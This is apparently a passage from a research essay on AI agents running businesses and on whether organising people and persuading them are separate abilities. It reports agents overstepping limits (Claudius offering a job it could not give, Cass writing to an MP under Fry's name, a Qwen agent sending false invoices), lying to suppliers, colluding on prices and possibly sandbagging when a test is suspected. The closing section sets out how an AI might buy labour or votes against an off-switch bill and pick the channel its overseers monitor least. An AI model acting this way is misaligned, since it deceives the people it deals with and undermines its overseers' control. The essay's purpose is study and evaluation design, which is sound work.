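In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of business with real customers. *Project Vend* describes how a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves at its request. Claudius did not know that they were also acting as its wholesaler.

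Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products. But it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods. It announced it would stop issuing discount codes, then started again within days. The shop lost money. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) says that none of the company's other agents had made a meaningful profit at that time either, even with regular help from staff.

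The shop did much better in a second phase, which Anthropic described that December in a follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on newer models, had a database of customers and could always see what it had paid for its stock. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Few weeks now ended in a loss.

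The second phase was also a small test of teamwork between AI agents. Anthropic added an agent that designed and ordered merchandise, and thinks this agent helped because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. A "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Claudius and Cash also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

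Anthropic notes that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. This matters for Karnofsky's scenario, in which an AI's workforce is mostly copies of itself. If one copy accepted a courier's forged photograph, another might too.

Claudius also exceeded its authority by trying to hire someone. After an employee reported seeing people take things without paying, Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and began to negotiate an hourly wage. Another employee told it that it had no authority to hire anyone and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down and said that the CEO would have to approve the job anyway. Claudius made the offer openly, to protect the shop, so it was probably a mistake and not an attempt to gain power.

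Many of Claudius's problems came from being persuaded, and none of the persuasion tests measures how easily an AI is persuaded. One employee claimed that a whole department had voted to name the CEO "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it without evidence. It eventually announced that an employee, Mihir, was the new CEO. When journalists at the Wall Street Journal tested a similar pair of agents, the shop bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon in financial ruin, according to Futurism. An AI that organised people would have to resist this kind of pressure, because its couriers could invent expenses or claim that it had promised them double pay.

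### Businesses without customers

The simulations leave out a large part of how a new business earns money, which is finding people and getting them to want what it sells. Customers come to a simulated vending machine in numbers that depend on things like the price, the season and the weather.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours. The company was impressed by its engineering, but the agent spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new users. The app grew from 61 to 66 users and earned nothing. The company's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a second experiment, in which seven agents each got $300 and 72 hours. None earned anything either. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never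 done.

Newer models have not solved the problem. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes a test that Andon Labs published on 5 December, in which three of the most advanced models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, a debit card and a website, and the agents could create other agents to help them. The rules banned unsolicited messages. All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the results for each business, which give these totals:

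| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but still lost more than twice as much per business as Astra. The ranking therefore shows which model wasted the least money rather than which was best at finding customers. Most human businesses would also struggle to make a profit in their first 77 hours.

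### Cass and the mugs

In one informal experiment, an agent had about two weeks to earn money to avoid being deleted. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built the agent, called Cass, and gave it email, social media accounts and a payment card. Fry released a video about the experiment in May, according to the blog post *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026). Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) gives a fuller account.

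Fry's team first gave Cass errands. When they asked it to report a pothole, it filed a complaint and then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament, signing the letter with Fry's name. It tried to buy 50 paperclips, but couldn't get past the checks that keep bots out, and ran up more than $100 in AI costs.

Cass then designed a mug with a programmer joke on it and opened an online shop, without anyone showing it how. The team told Cass that if it hadn't sold a mug by 9 a.m., they would switch it off and erase its memory. Cass made no sales, although it pitched the mug to the Science Museum, posted about it on social media, and emailed a newspaper's technology editor, explaining that it was an AI and would be switched off at 9 a.m.

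The experiment tested both abilities on the same problem. Cass could organise a shop but couldn't persuade anyone to buy from it. One night and one mug are too little to show that it was generally worse at persuasion than at organising. The appeal to the editor doesn't show that Cass wanted to survive. The team had given it a sales target and a deadline, and an agent that cared only about the target might have mentioned the deadline because it made a good story.

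Cass was also easy to manipulate. Fry contacted it from another phone, posing as an engineer called George. The team had told Cass not to trust George with anything sensitive. George claimed that Cass was about to lose its memory and could get it back only by disclosing everything. According to *Human Resources Director*, Cass handed over its passwords and then posted them on a public website.

### Persuasion inside the organising tests

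A business has to persuade suppliers as well as customers. In Vending-Bench 2, agents can save a lot of money by getting suppliers to lower their prices, and some agents lie to do it. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it had paid its previous distributor about a fifth less than it really had. In another run, it told a supplier that a competitor was charging it $1.00 for sodas that really cost it $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price.

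An agent's bank balance partly measures persuasion, because a supplier may lower a price after believing a false quote. Nobody has measured how much of the balance comes from persuasion. Andon Labs says that the best models get good prices either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers, and the balance doesn't show which method a model used. A high score doesn't require lying, since Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest score, never lied.

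Agents also have to deal with one another in Vending-Bench Arena, where several of them run machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its games, while Claude Opus 5.5 considered them about thirty times and decided against them each time. A rival that sticks to an agreement is a little like a helper, but the agent has to persuade it and can't give it orders.

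Hiring also involves both abilities. When Luna interviewed applicants for shop jobs by phone, it had to judge them and make them want the job.

Tests of organising often include some persuasion, but a typical persuasion test is a single conversation in which the AI has no money to manage and doesn't need to remember anything from one week to the next. The ratings below are judgements.

| Test | Planning and keeping records | Directing people | Convincing people |
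|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Some | None | A little, to pass identity checks |
| Vending-Bench 2 | A lot | None | Some, with suppliers |
| AutoVend | A lot | None | None |
| Project Vend | A lot | A little | Some, with customers |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Some | None | A lot, with customers |
| Google DeepMind's persuasion study | None | None | A lot |

The column for directing people is nearly empty, although the coordination-led route depends on this ability most. A model might run 20 vending machines perfectly and still give couriers instructions they couldn't follow.

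### A test that would separate them

Researchers could separate the two abilities by varying how much direction people need and how much convincing they need, independently of each other. For example, an AI could work for a food bank under four conditions:

| | Little direction needed | Much direction needed |
|---|---|---|
| **No convincing needed** | A willing helper takes one box to one address | Twenty paid workers pack and deliver 400 boxes over two weeks |
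| **Much convincing needed** | Twenty sceptics each decide whether to donate £5 | Twenty sceptics have to agree to help, and then pack and deliver the boxes |

The researchers would pay the workers a fixed wage regardless of the outcome, so the AI would gain nothing by charming them. The workers would follow instructions exactly without filling in gaps, so a box would be returned if the AI forgot to give a flat number. The sceptics could donate by pressing a button, so they would need no instructions. The AI would have the same tools and the same limits on its messages in every condition. The message limits matter because AI's lead over elite debaters depended on writing faster and at greater length.

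The most informative comparison is between the paid workers and the donors. These invented scores, out of 100, show what researchers might find if they tested three models:

| Model | Directing, if there is one ability | Convincing, if there is one ability | Directing, if there are two | Convincing, if there are two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 80 | 35 |
| B | 55 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 30 | 75 |

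If organising and persuading depend on one general ability, the model that is best at directing workers will also be best at convincing donors. If they depend on two separate abilities, how well a model directs workers will only weakly predict how well it convinces donors.

A real study would need many more models and at least two tests of each ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that results from different persuasion tests barely agree, so a persuasion test whose results disagreed with those of an organising test might disagree with every other test too. The evidence for two abilities would be much stronger if results agreed within each group of tests but not between the organising and persuasion groups.

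Random variation could also make one ability look like two. Kimi K3's final assets in AutoVend, for instance, varied widely between runs. The correlation that researchers observe between two tests is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

where a test's reliability is the correlation between its results when researchers run it twice. If the true correlation were 0.9 and the reliabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, researchers would observe only about 0.49. They might conclude that the abilities were largely separate when they were nearly the same.

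Comparing weak models with strong ones causes the opposite problem, because strong models tend to do better at everything. Suppose that directing and convincing have a correlation of 0.7, and that each has a correlation of 0.8 with a test of general knowledge. Among models with equal general knowledge, the correlation would be

(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.17

so general ability would explain most of the link.

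Researchers could also try to improve one ability at a time. A checklist like the one that helped Claudius should make a model better at directing the workers. A sheet of facts about the food bank should make it better at convincing the donors, since facts did most to persuade people in the political experiments. If each aid improved only its intended score, that would be good evidence that the two abilities are separate.

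The condition with sceptics who also have to deliver the boxes would show how well a model combines persuading with organising. If it convinces half of the sceptics and its workers deliver 80% of their boxes, it should manage about 40% of the deliveries when it has to do both. A much lower result would suggest that combining the two causes additional difficulties. For example, the model might make promises to win people over and then forget them when drawing up the rota.

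None of the tests above varies the two demands independently. AutoVend is close to the condition with paid workers. Google DeepMind's study is close to the one with donors, since people could sign a petition straight after the conversation. Running the same models through both would be an easy first step, though the two tests differ in many other ways.

Existing scores suggest that persuading people and acquiring resources may be separate abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 was one of the best models at rational persuasion, but in Vending-Bench 2 it made $5,422, little more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's $9,619. This evidence is weak because Fable 5.1 may have suspected it was being tested, as its successor did, and played too cautiously.

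### What an able AI would choose

Even a perfect test of both abilities would show only what an AI could do. An AI equally good at both would still have to consider how much each costs. With $15,000, about what GPT-6 Astra earned in its simulated year, it could pay for 600 jobs at the $25 typical of RentAHuman. At Chen and colleagues' estimate of $48 to $74 per voter, it would win over about 200 to 300 people with the same money. Those 600 jobs could fill a building with equipment, but 300 votes would defeat the off-switch bill only if the referendum were very close.

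An agent's choice between organising and persuading would also depend on which was more closely overseen. If its principal had to approve every payment but nobody read its conversations, it might turn to persuasion even if it was much better at organising. An agent with a company card and closely monitored conversations might organise instead, even if it was much better at persuasion.

Whether an AI needed to organise people or persuade them would also depend on its goal. An AI that wanted a law repealed would have to persuade people, because couriers can't repeal one. If it wanted a server installed, even a sympathetic public would need someone to tell them where to put it. People chose the goal in all the tests of organising described here, so the scores don't show which goal an AI would choose for itself.
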